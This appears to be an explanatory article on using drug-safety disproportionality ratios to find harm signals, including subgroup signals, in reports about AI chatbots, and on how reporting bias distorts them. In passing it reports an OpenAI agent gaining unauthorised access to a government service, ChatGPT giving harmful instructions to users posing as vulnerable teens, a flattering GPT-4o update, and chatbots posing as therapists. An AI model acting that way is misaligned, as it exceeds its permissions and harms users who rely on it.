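# Drug-safety reporting ratios applied to harm reports about AI systems, and how reporting bias distorts subgroup signals

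## How does drug safety turn voluntary reports into a warning sign?

Disproportionality analysis is a statistical method for searching large collections of side-effect reports for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than the rest of the collection would predict. In pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale, analysts use it mainly to decide which suspected side effects deserve a closer look. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, trace the idea to the 1970s and the first working version to 1992. A few organisations began routinely screening their databases with it in the late 1990s.

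People now also report harm from AI systems such as chatbots, and the same ratios can be calculated from those reports. It is harder to tell whether the ratios could show that one group of users, such as teenagers, women or speakers of a minority language, is harmed more than others. No published study appears to have calculated these ratios for AI harm reports, so any judgment about whether they would work must rest on experience with drugs and on an argument about which parts of that experience apply to AI.

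### Why a count of reports is not a risk

Before a drug goes on sale, its maker tests it on a limited number of people for a limited time. A reaction that strikes one patient in 10,000 will probably not occur in a trial of 3,000. Regulators collect reports from ordinary use to catch reactions that the trials were too small or too short to find. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) see the early detection of rare, unexpected, late or long-lasting reactions as the method's central purpose. They rate voluntary reports as the best source for serious events that are rare but, when they occur, often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart rhythm.

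Doctors, pharmacists, patients and relatives send the reports, either to a regulator or to the company that makes the product. The reports are voluntary in that someone noticed a suspected harm and chose to report it. Companies must by law pass on the reports they receive, so a database full of company submissions can still depend on people choosing to report.

Older studies of American reports use three databases: FAERS for drugs, VAERS for vaccines and MAUDE for medical devices. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace these and four smaller or more specialised databases, which together took in about 6 million reports a year. Drug and vaccine reports moved first. The agency promised device reports by the end of May, but FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements*, its schedule for companies that file them, gives 27 July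 as the date of the switch. In mid-August The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still treated MAUDE as a separate database. AEMS now displays vaccine reports, but according to Fiscus, in *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, the VAERS website, reporting infrastructure and reporting requirements have not changed. CDC WONDER, the older tool for searching vaccine reports, is still available and gives more of the narrative detail.

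Six million reports a year provide very little evidence about risk, because risk is the number of people harmed divided by the number who took the drug, and the database contains neither number. Suppose 12 reports link a drug to liver injury. Those 12 reports could reflect very different risks. If 1,000 people took the drug and every injury was reported, the risk was 1.2 per cent. If a million people took it and only one injury in twenty was reported, 240 people were injured and the risk was 0.024 per cent, fifty times lower.

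The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* gives four reasons why nobody can determine the incidence of a harm from device reports alone: people under-report, reports contain errors, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the database has no information on how often people use the device. Users who open the FDA's AEMS dashboard must first acknowledge a notice against using the data to compare event rates between products.

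An analyst could try to fill the gap with sales or prescription figures. Fusaroli and colleagues note that combining numbers from two different sources introduces other distortions, and that researchers developed disproportionality analysis, which uses only the data in the reporting database, partly to avoid them.

### The two-by-two table

Drug-safety analysts compare the share of a drug's reports that name a particular reaction, such as liver injury, with the same share among reports for other drugs. If a drug's sales double, its reports of liver injury should roughly double, but so should its reports of headache and rash, so the share that name liver injury should stay about the same. An unusually high share is therefore a better warning sign than a high count.

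Take an invented database of 10,000 reports, 200 of which concern drug X. Every report falls into one of four cells.

| | Reports that name liver injury | Reports that name only other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| All other drugs (the comparison reports) | c = 196 | d = 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 208 | 9,792 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

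PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Liver injury appears in 12 of the 200 reports for drug X (6 per cent) and in 196 of the 9,800 comparison reports (2 per cent), so the PRR is 3.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds in place of shares. Among the reports for drug X, the odds that a report names liver injury are a to b; among the comparison reports they are c to d. Dividing gives

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc

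which here is (12 × 9,604) / (188 × 196), or about 3.13. When a harm makes up a small part of all reports, b is nearly as large as a+b and d nearly as large as c+d, so the two ratios come out close together. For a harm that fills half of a drug's reports they would differ a good deal.

Twelve reports could easily have been nine or sixteen, so an analyst needs some measure of chance. The usual one is a 95 per cent confidence interval, worked out on the logarithm of the ROR because the ratio itself is lopsided: it cannot fall below zero but has no ceiling. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the ROR is

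√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

With the numbers above, the sum under the root is 0.0833 + 0.0053 + 0.0051 + 0.0001 = 0.0939, and its square root is 0.306. The smallest cell contributes nearly nine tenths of the sum. This is typical, so a vast database does little to make a ratio based on a handful of cases more precise. The logarithm of 3.13 is 1.140. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.540 and 1.741, and converting these back to ratios gives an interval from 1.7 to 5.7. The whole interval lies above 1, the value that would mean liver injury is no more prominent among reports for drug X than elsewhere.

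If the database were a quarter of the size with the same proportions (a = 3, b = 47, c = 49, d = 2,401), the PRR would still be 3 and the ROR still 3.13. But the standard error would double, and the interval would run from 0.94 to 10.4. With only three reports, the pattern could well be due to chance.

### The information component and small counts

A third measure, the information component (IC), starts from the number of reports one would expect if drug and harm had nothing to do with each other. Drug X accounts for 200 of 10,000 reports, or 2 per cent. If liver injury were spread evenly across drugs, drug X would have 2 per cent of the 208 liver reports, which is 4.16. The IC is the logarithm, to base 2, of observed over expected:

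IC = log₂ [a(a+b+c+d) / ((a+b)(a+c))]

An IC of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. Here the IC is log₂(12/4.16), or 1.53.

The ratio of observed to expected reports becomes less reliable as the expected count falls. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, holds almost 40 million reports after duplicates are removed, yet the expected count for most pairs of drug and harm is a small fraction of one. A single report can then produce an enormous ratio. Analysts therefore shrink the estimate, commonly by adding one half to both the observed and the expected count before taking the logarithm of the ratio. This barely changes the result when the counts are large, but moves it much closer to zero when they are small.

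Shrinkage matters most when counts are small, as two examples from VigiBase show. Fusaroli and colleagues found 274 reports that linked the antidepressant venlafaxine to rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, where 71 were expected. The plain and shrunken formulas both give an IC of about 1.9, the value they publish, with an interval from 1.7 to 2.1. In contrast, up to 1998 the database held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, against 0.03 expected. That is more than thirty times the expected number, and the plain formula gives an IC of about 5. Adding a half to both numbers changes the ratio to 1.5/0.53 and lowers the IC to 1.5, with an interval so wide that Fusaroli and colleagues count no significant disproportionality. The vaccine does not cause autism, so the caution was right here, but the same caution can hide a weak but genuine association.

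### Where to set the alarm

A database yields a ratio for every pair of drug and harm, and nobody can study them all, so analysts set a threshold for which ones to investigate. The table shows three common rules from Cutroneo and colleagues, applied to the invented drug in the full database and in the quarter-sized one. Chi-square, in the second row, measures how far the four cells depart from what we would expect if the drug and the harm were unrelated.

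| Measure | Common rule for an alarm | Full database, 12 reports | Quarter-sized database, 3 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROR | At least 3 reports; lower 95% limit above 1 | Lower limit 1.7: alarm | Lower limit 0.94: no alarm |
| PRR | At least 3 reports; PRR of 2 or more; chi-square of 4 or more | PRR 3, chi-square 13.5: alarm | PRR 3, chi-square 2.1: no alarm |
| IC (shrunken) | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Lower limit 0.5: alarm | Lower limit −0.9: no alarm |

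These conventions vary. Some analysts require five reports instead of three, and Cutroneo and colleagues accept that the minimum may depend on the database, the drug and the harm under study. Some judge the PRR by its confidence interval and leave out chi-square. Others use the empirical Bayes geometric mean, which also shrinks small counts, and flag a signal when its lower limit reaches 2.

The choice of threshold matters much more than the choice of ratio. In *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015) tested 15 detection rules, built on five measures, using 220 products with a reference list of side effects. They ran the rules on seven databases belonging to companies, a national authority and international bodies. No rule performed best everywhere. Performance depended strongly on the threshold,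 but changing the ratio made no appreciable difference to the performance an analyst could achieve. A lower threshold catches more of the real side effects but also produces more false alarms.

Candore and colleagues also found that a rule's performance depends on the database, so an organisation does best to test a rule on its own reports. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to borrow the method, because "three reports and a PRR of 2" is a convention among people who handle drug reports and cannot be assumed to work for other kinds of reports.

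Even a well-chosen threshold produces many false signals. If a screen flags every drug-event pair whose 95 per cent interval lies entirely above the value expected with no association, it would flag about 2,500 of 100,000 unrelated pairs by chance, assuming the intervals are exact. Shrinkage and minimum counts reduce that number, but they don't correct systematic errors, which cause most of the problems with voluntary reports.

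### How a harm becomes a row in the database

Fusaroli and colleagues describe five steps between a harm and its place in the two-by-two table, and a report can disappear or change at each one.

The process starts when someone takes a drug and something goes wrong. People who take the drug and stay well send no report, so the database has no count of everyone who took it to use as a denominator. The people who take a particular drug may also have already been prone to the harm because of their age, the illness being treated or other medicines.

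Then someone has to recognise the harm and connect it with the drug. Liver injury may need a blood test to detect, and doctors do not order the same tests for every kind of patient. A herbal remedy or over-the-counter medicine may never come up in the consultation. A long delay between taking the drug and the harm makes the link harder to see, while an existing warning in the product information makes it easier.

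The next step is reporting, and most harms are lost at this step or earlier. The chance that a recognised harm is reported depends on its severity, how new the drug is, media attention, and whether the person concerned knows about the reporting system and is willing to use it. This chance also varies between countries and over time.

Staff code each report by translating the reporter's words into standard terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), and the term they choose determines which cell of the table the report is counted in. Italian reporters, for example, have confused delirium with delusion because the words look alike. Errors can also create a false association. VigiBase contains 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema, a genetic swelling disorder, with the drug lanadelumab, compared with an expected 0.6. Doctors prescribe lanadelumab only for hereditary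 angioedema, so most of these reports very likely describe the patients' original illness, entered in the wrong field or reported as a precaution.

The breadth of the term used to group reports also affects whether a signal appears. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, can weaken the immune system. Under the single term "respiratory tract infection", Fusaroli and colleagues found 3 reports against 2 expected, which is no meaningful excess. When they added related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis, they found 109 reports against 83 expected, and for all infections together, 659 against 304. With efalizumab, however, the broad category of nerve damage showed no clear excess (23 reports against 16 expected), and the association appeared only under narrow terms such as demyelinating polyneuropathy (10 against 2). The choice of categories in a reporting system therefore partly determines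 which signals its ratios can detect.

The last step is transmission, in which the coded report goes from doctor to company to regulator to international database. Duplicates arise when several parties report the same event, and systems lose fields when they store data differently. Since 1 October 2026 the FDA has required companies that send drug reports through its electronic gateway to use one data standard, which should reduce the loss of fields.

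Medical devices give a recent example of how much information can be lost after someone has noticed an event and passed it on. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* of summary reports, in which a manufacturer bundles many events into one submission. In 57 per cent of these reports, the manufacturer described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 11 per cent, the manufacturer wrongly marked the submission as a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

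### What a ratio can support

A pair that crosses the threshold warrants investigation. Cutroneo and colleagues call the number a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and reserve "signal" for an association that someone has examined and judged likely enough to justify checking. Neither is a risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A few studies have found a weak correlation between reporting ratios and true relative risks, but only for side effects that were already known.

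The PRR compares shares of reports, so a drug can have a high PRR for one harm because it causes few others. Suppose drug X had caused half as many headaches, rashes and other complaints, so that b fell from 188 to 94. Its share of liver reports would rise from 6 to 11 per cent and its PRR from 3 to 5.7, with no additional cases of liver injury.

A high ratio also does not show which drug caused the reaction. Hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood-pressure drug, has 512 reports of cough in VigiBase against 455 expected. Doctors often prescribe it with ACE inhibitors, another class of blood-pressure drugs, which are known to cause cough. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed all reports that mentioned an ACE inhibitor, 322 reports of cough remained, slightly fewer than the 331 expected. Publicity can also raise a ratio, as can differences in age or sex between patients on one drug and those on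 others.

After an alarm, reviewers first check whether the product information already lists the reaction. Then they read the individual reports to see whether the cases resemble each other, whether the timing fits, whether the patient was taking anything else, and whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug. For this they need the narratives, the free-text accounts of what happened, which the public FAERS files leave out to protect patients' privacy. Outside researchers may have to file a freedom-of-information request to get them, and many work without them. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that a growing literature presents ratios from open databases as findings about cause or comparative safety, with no clinical review.

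Reading the reports can also reveal signals that the ratio misses. Montelukast, an asthma drug, has 31 reports of photosensitivity in VigiBase, fewer than the 37 expected, so no threshold would have flagged it. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the database, still identified a signal in 2009, based on 16 cases from eight countries. Montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of them. In four cases the reaction cleared up after the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it came back when the patient started again.

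## What voluntary reports about AI systems exist, and what do they record?

AI systems have no equivalent of FAERS or VigiBase. Accounts of harm are spread across news catalogues, consumer agencies' files, company servers, a support group's records, Reddit threads and the FDA's device reports, each with its own format. An analyst looking for a subgroup signal needs to know which system each report concerns, what the harm was and which group the harmed person belongs to. The analyst also needs to know the system's version, because a company can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight without changing its name.

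### Catalogues of news stories

Anyone can submit an entry to the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs, but most entries begin as news stories. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, an average of between four and five reports per incident, and most of the reports were press articles. By September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1,697. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to find incidents in international news. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) puts its size at more than 17,000 incidents.

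A reporting odds ratio for teenagers and self-harm, calculated from either catalogue, would mean very little. Each row in a drug database is a suspected harm to one person, and the comparison reports include many ordinary complaints, such as headaches and rashes. Newspapers rarely cover the ordinary complaints of chatbot users, so all four cells of the two-by-two table would hold events that an editor found worth printing. The ratio would show only whether self-harm appears more often in stories about teenagers than in stories about adults.

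The entries also record different kinds of events. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) discusses three records together. Two, one from each catalogue, concern the death of the same 16-year-old, whose parents sued OpenAI. The third covers a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which ChatGPT gave harmful instructions to users posing as vulnerable adolescents. An analyst who merged the catalogues without reading the entries would count the death twice and include an experiment that harmed nobody.

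The person harmed often never used the AI system. Of the five incidents on the AI Incident Database's home page in September 2026, four concerned people accused or convicted of using a tool against others or to plan an attack. Two of them were police officers who had tracked women with number-plate readers. Only the fifth incident closely resembles an adverse drug reaction. An AI scribe, which is software that writes up medical appointments, added a false note about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record.

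A rising total also does not show that harm is rising. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three things that incident counts mix together: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Its test case, chatbots and self-harm, suggests that careful analysis of news data can still be informative. The public-health model in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides incident counts by estimates of use, corrects for reporting delays, and uses Google search trends to distinguish changes in risk from bursts of attention. Disproportionality analysis does not need estimates of use, but neither paper calculates an ROR or PRR, and no other published study of AI harm reports appears to do so.

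### Reports from the people concerned

A database of individual experiences could fill the table if each record concerned one person and people also reported everyday problems. In the United States, the complaint files of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, partly fit that description. State attorneys general also take complaints, and some share theirs with the FTC.

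The public knows the chatbot complaints mainly through journalists. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on complaints about ChatGPT obtained through a freedom-of-information request, some of them about mental illness. A set published by FedScoop ranges from slow service and missing customer support to a conversation with ChatGPT after a son's funeral. The routine complaints are useful because they supply the comparison groups in a reporting ratio. But some people were complaining about cryptocurrency services they had confused with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so even the product name needs checking. The FTC's general complaint form has an optional question about age range and none about model version.

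Some complaints come from organisations. In June 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and a large group of other organisations asked the FTC to investigate chatbots on Character.AI and Meta AI that pose as licensed therapists. According to TJLP (2025), the filing includes several examples of how the companies deploy these products. A count of complaints would include the filing as one complaint, the same as a complaint from a single user.

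AI companies probably hold far more reports than any agency. Most chatbots have buttons for rating or flagging an answer, and the company can match each flag to the model version and to whatever it knows about the account holder. Companies rarely publish these reports, so outsiders cannot tell how many there are or who sends them.

The most detailed public description of individual reports comes from the Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal. It collected accounts of mental harm through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues screened 237 responses and kept 185 for *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). People wrote 95 of these about themselves, and relatives, partners or friends wrote the other 90. ChatGPT features in 126 accounts and Character.AI in 15. Four accounts describe a death by suicide.

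The form for relatives collects much of what a usable database would need, but not all of it. It has tick-boxes for the platform and for 14 types of harm, from hospitalisation to divorce, and questions about age, gender and country. It has no questions about the chatbot's version, or about language or ethnicity. The date of the harm could stand in for the version, but only 86 accounts give the month in which the harm began. Age is known for 171 people and gender for only 80, including six of the 95 people who wrote about themselves. The relatives' form words the gender question as "What is your gender?", so some answers may describe the relative.

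Thirteen of the 185 accounts concern someone under 18. Suicidal thoughts appear in 11 accounts, so if age made no difference, one would expect fewer than one of those 11 to involve a minor. Twelve of the 13 minors wrote for themselves, but someone else wrote more than half of the accounts about adults of known age. Relatives described a loss of insight more often than people writing about themselves did, by 38 percentage points, and Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it. Comparing minors with adults would therefore partly compare people's own accounts with those written by their families.

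Even the type of harm is uncertain. Pairs of clinically experienced raters read each account and agreed 71 per cent of the time on whether it described delusions. Their kappa was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Morrin and colleagues treat the collection as preliminary signal detection that cannot establish prevalence or cause.

MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, covers devices that contain AI but holds few reports about them. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA had received 489 reports for 36 devices, about 5 per cent of the devices in the study. Of these, 458 described malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death. The report form has fields for the patient's age, sex, race and ethnicity, but a malfunction report need not involve an injured patient,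 and the 31 reports of injury or death are too few to break down by group.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* notes that it is also unclear how well the system picks up problems specific to AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found the relevant reports by searching for the names of manufacturers and their devices, then sorted the problems into 27 standard categories. One category covers all software, including AI, so it could contain both an algorithm that misreads scans of women and a program that crashes.

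### Posts that nobody filed as reports

Social media provides the most reports. Rowe and colleagues started with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then sorted these into 12 categories and 47 subcategories derived from the posts. Some of these harms are missing from expert lists or barely appear in them, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

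Many of the posts would not count as reports in the drug-safety sense. The researchers deliberately included fears about AI if the writer expressed real distress. They also set the filter to miss as few relevant posts as possible, which led to false alarms. When two of them checked 50 posts that the model had flagged, 35 were about harm from AI. A later sorting step removes some of the others. The model labelled who was harmed only in broad categories, from the writer to people in general, and did not label age, sex or ethnicity. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

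Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, studied a single forum for longer. They collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 users between December 2022 and November 2025 and identified recurring topics with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks text down into a small set of recognisable features. Two of the topics were using ChatGPT for therapy (2,253 posts) and feeling attached to it as a companion (2,926 posts). Only 364 posts were about both.

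The team plotted each topic's share of posts over time and tested whether the slope changed at any of 12 major product releases. Both shares turned upwards at the release of the GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024. To find out how early anyone could have noticed, the researchers fed the posts in date order into a monitoring test that keeps its false-alarm rate fixed no matter how often someone checks the results. The test detected the growth in emotional use by October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update of GPT-4o in April 2025. The researchers analysed past data, already knowing the outcome, and do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the change.

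The study also contains the closest thing to a PRR in work on AI. Privacy concerns appear in 3.5 per cent of the posts about therapy alone and 0.4 per cent of those about companionship alone, a ratio of 8.3 with an interval from 4.4 to 15.6. This ratio is calculated in the same way as the one for drug X and liver injury, but it compares two topics of conversation, and a subgroup signal would need to compare two groups of people. The posts are also not necessarily about harm. A fifth of the therapy posts describe a benefit, compared with 1.8 per cent of posts overall, so the rise after May 2024 is better evidence of a change in use than of injury.

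When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints on the forum (30 per cent) involved emotional use, although OpenAI's research found that under 2 per cent of messages involved companionship or social or emotional issues. Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how strongly the change affected people. It could equally mean that people who lost a companion were much more likely to post than people who got worse help with spreadsheet formulas. The posts alone are not enough to separate the size of an effect from the probability that someone reports it.

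| Source | Who files | How many | System and version | Type of harm | Person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, mostly from news stories | Over 1,600 incidents | If the story gives them | Classified afterwards | If the story describes them |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Over 17,000 incidents | If the story gives them | Classified by software | If the story describes them |
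| FTC complaints | Consumers, families, advocacy groups | Known from batches released to journalists | Product named, sometimes wrongly; no version field | Mostly free text | Optional age range |
| Feedback inside products | Users | Unpublished | The company can match both | Set categories or free text | Whatever the account reveals |
| Human Line Project | Users, relatives, partners, friends | 185 usable accounts | Platform yes, version no | Tick-boxes and free text | Age for 171, gender for 80 |
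| Reddit posts | Anyone | 575,000 posts | If the writer mentions them | 12 categories, assigned by a language model | No demographic label |
| FDA device reports on AI | Mostly manufacturers | 489 for 36 devices | Device named; AI not marked | Standard problem codes | Fields for age, sex, race and ethnicity |

### A proposal for reports that someone could count

Jessica Dai, who led the r/ChatGPT study, and three colleagues propose a purpose-built alternative in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026). People who use or are affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, decides which patterns will trigger action, and acts when they appear. The paper's working example is VAERS, in which unusually frequent reports of one reaction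 to one vaccine lead to an investigation.

The authors know of no public mechanism of this kind for AI systems in mainstream use. They rule out news catalogues because an entry can concern any AI system and usually describes an event in the news, which allows little more than a rough count of how often such events occur. Bug bounties, which pay people to find flaws, collect individual reports, but the companies that run them typically fix each flaw separately and do not look for patterns.

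Who runs a reporting system affects what anyone can learn from it. A company that collects reports on its own product knows when it changed the model and can change it again, but it can also ignore the results. A regulator or charity can put pressure on the company from outside but knows little beyond what the reports contain. An organisation that buys the AI system, such as a hospital that collects doctors' notes on an AI scribe's mistakes, falls between the two.

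The content of the form is equally open. In one of the proposal's examples, applicants to a bank that uses a loan algorithm report suspected discrimination and give only their demographic details. The test in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) needs nothing more from each report, because it compares a group's share of reports with its share of the population. An ROR would also need other kinds of complaint for comparison.

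Part of Dai and colleagues' case is that a fault may never attract attention on social media if it affects only a small share of users and can't be turned into a popular post. Examples of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, by contrast, spread quickly online because the problem affected nearly everyone and made funny screenshots. Their best precedent for a subgroup finding is RegretsReporter, a browser extension that Mozilla used to collect volunteers' reports of YouTube recommendations they regretted. The reports showed that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

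### What the law will add

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses adverse event reporting for AI, using FAERS, VAERS and aviation's confidential reporting system as reference points. Current and upcoming AI laws are narrower than those systems because they mostly require companies to report serious incidents, whereas drug companies must also pass on suspected harms that patients and doctors report to them.

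Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, normally within 15 days. The provider must report only once it has established that the system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely. As The National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority, but the complaint must allege a breach of the Act, and a person harmed by a chatbot may not know whether one occurred.

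California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office and lets the public report them too. The definition centres on catastrophic risks and loss of control, so ordinary bad advice from a chatbot falls outside it. The state's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, is closer to everyday use. As passed in 2025, it requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The law forbids them to include personal information, so the totals will not show how many of those users were teenagers.

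On 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service in June, Australia announced plans to require developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report incidents to the government. A new regulator would oversee the reporting, according to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The review behind the announcement, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but this set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The measures are part of planned AI standards legislation,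 which is expected to reach parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The review's examples of reportable incidents are misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents, which developers can see for themselves, whereas a user's account of being harmed by a chatbot would need a different channel.

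## How are these ratios used to find groups at higher risk?

Some medicines are more dangerous for older people, one sex or people of low body weight, and a ratio calculated from everyone's reports can miss this. Drug-safety analysts therefore also divide the reports by age, sex or country, and then calculate one of three ratios. Any of the three can produce a finding that sounds like "the risk is higher in women", but they measure different things.

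### Three ratios from the same reports

Drug X, the invented drug from earlier, had 200 of the 10,000 reports in a database, and 12 of those 200 listed liver injury. Suppose each report also included the patient's sex.

| | Reports that name liver injury | Reports that name only other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Women, drug X | a₁ = 9 | b₁ = 111 |
| Women, all other drugs | c₁ = 145 | d₁ = 5,655 |
| Men, drug X | a₂ = 3 | b₂ = 77 |
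| Men, all other drugs | c₂ = 51 | d₂ = 3,949 |

The within-group ROR is the ordinary ROR calculated from one group's reports. For women, it shows whether liver injury is more prominent in their reports about drug X than in their reports about other drugs:

Within-group ROR = (a₁/b₁) / (c₁/d₁)

This gives 3.16 for women (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 6.4) and 3.02 for men (0.9 to 9.9). The usual rule flags the women's result but not the men's. The two ratios are almost equal, and the men's interval is wider because it is based on three reports, so these results don't show that only women have a problem with drug X.

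The between-group ROR leaves out the other drugs and compares women with men among the reports about drug X:

Between-group ROR = (a₁/b₁) / (a₂/b₂)

The result is 2.08, and the same comparison among reports about all other drugs gives 1.99. In this database, liver injury makes up a larger share of women's reports whatever drug they took, so the 2.08 is little evidence on its own that drug X harms women's livers more than men's.

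To find out whether the association between drug and harm is itself stronger in women, an analyst divides one within-group ROR by the other:

Ratio of RORs = [(a₁/b₁) / (c₁/d₁)] / [(a₂/b₂) / (c₂/d₂)]

In this example, the ratio of RORs is 3.16/3.02, or 1.05. Dividing the between-group ROR for drug X by the one for all other drugs (2.08/1.99) gives the same number, so the ratio of RORs removes any difference between the sexes that applies equally to every drug. The standard error of its logarithm is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is always larger than that of either within-group ROR. The interval here runs from 0.26 to 4.2, so twelve reports are too few to rule out a roughly fourfold difference in either direction.

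The choice of ratio greatly changes the findings. *Systematic Analysis of Adverse Event Reports for Sex Differences* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) searched FAERS reports from 2004 to 2011 on drugs for 20 common kinds of treatment. Using the between-group ROR, the team found 736 pairs of drug and harm for which the odds differed at least twofold between the sexes. Some of these differences had little to do with the drug. For example, women report hair loss more than men do across the database, so the between-group ROR tends to flag it for many drugs. When the team switched to a logistic regression that tests the ratio of RORs, only 266 pairs remained.

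The insomnia reports in *Real-world analysis of gender differences in drug-induced insomnia* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2026) show that the ratio of RORs can point in the opposite direction from a simple count. FAERS holds 3,800 reports of insomnia with the antidepressant duloxetine from women and 1,235 from men, yet the within-group ROR is higher for men (7.95 against 7.19). The men's ROR is 1.11 times the women's (interval about 1.03 to 1.18). The difference is statistically significant, as it was for 15 of the 20 drugs with the most insomnia reports, but at 11 per cent it is small enough that a slight difference in reporting habits could explain it.

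None of the three ratios can detect a group that suffers more of every harm. If drug X caused twice as many liver injuries in women and twice as many of all their other complaints, a₁ would be 18 and b₁ would be 222, and every ratio above would stay the same. Lu, Suzuki and Wang (2023), in *Statistical methods for exploring spontaneous adverse event reporting databases*, acknowledge this limitation in tests that compare one harm with a drug's other harms. They also describe a method that, for a single harm, compares the proportion of women among one drug's reports with the proportion among other drugs' reports. This method has a different weakness, because if women are the main users of a drug, they will usually file most of the reports. When applied to all drugs in FAERS, it tends to flag treatments for breast and prostate cancer.

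### Signals that appear after splitting

VigiBase contains 297 reports that link the antibiotic ceftriaxone to hepatitis, fewer than the 350 expected, so ordinary screening would not flag the pair. When Fusaroli and colleagues split the reports by age, they found 58 reports where 34 were expected at ages 75 to 86, and 31 where 13 were expected among patients over 86. Ceftriaxone has no known toxic effect on the liver in younger people unless their liver is already badly impaired, so including their reports had hidden the excess among older patients. The product information now lists hepatitis.

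Most people who take finasteride are men. The drug has 59 reports of breast cancer against 47 expected, a difference well within chance. The expected count is that high because it comes from a database that includes many women, who get breast cancer far more often than men. Among men alone, there are 47 reports against 1 expected, and among women alone, there are 7 against 2.

Older patients on ceftriaxone appear to be at higher risk than younger ones, but the finasteride numbers are not evidence that men on the drug are more likely to get breast cancer than women on it. Splitting the finasteride reports by sex only removed a distortion that had hidden an association between the drug and breast cancer. That association is still uncertain. The product information mentions male breast cancer, but patient registry studies have given conflicting results.

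Splitting reports by age can also remove a false signal. VigiBase has 36 reports of growth retardation with the polio vaccine, where 11 would be expected. But very young children are the usual recipients of the vaccine and also the people most at risk of growth retardation. Among children aged 28 days to two years, Fusaroli and colleagues counted 34 reports against 31 expected, which is not a meaningful excess.

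### A search through 15.4 million reports

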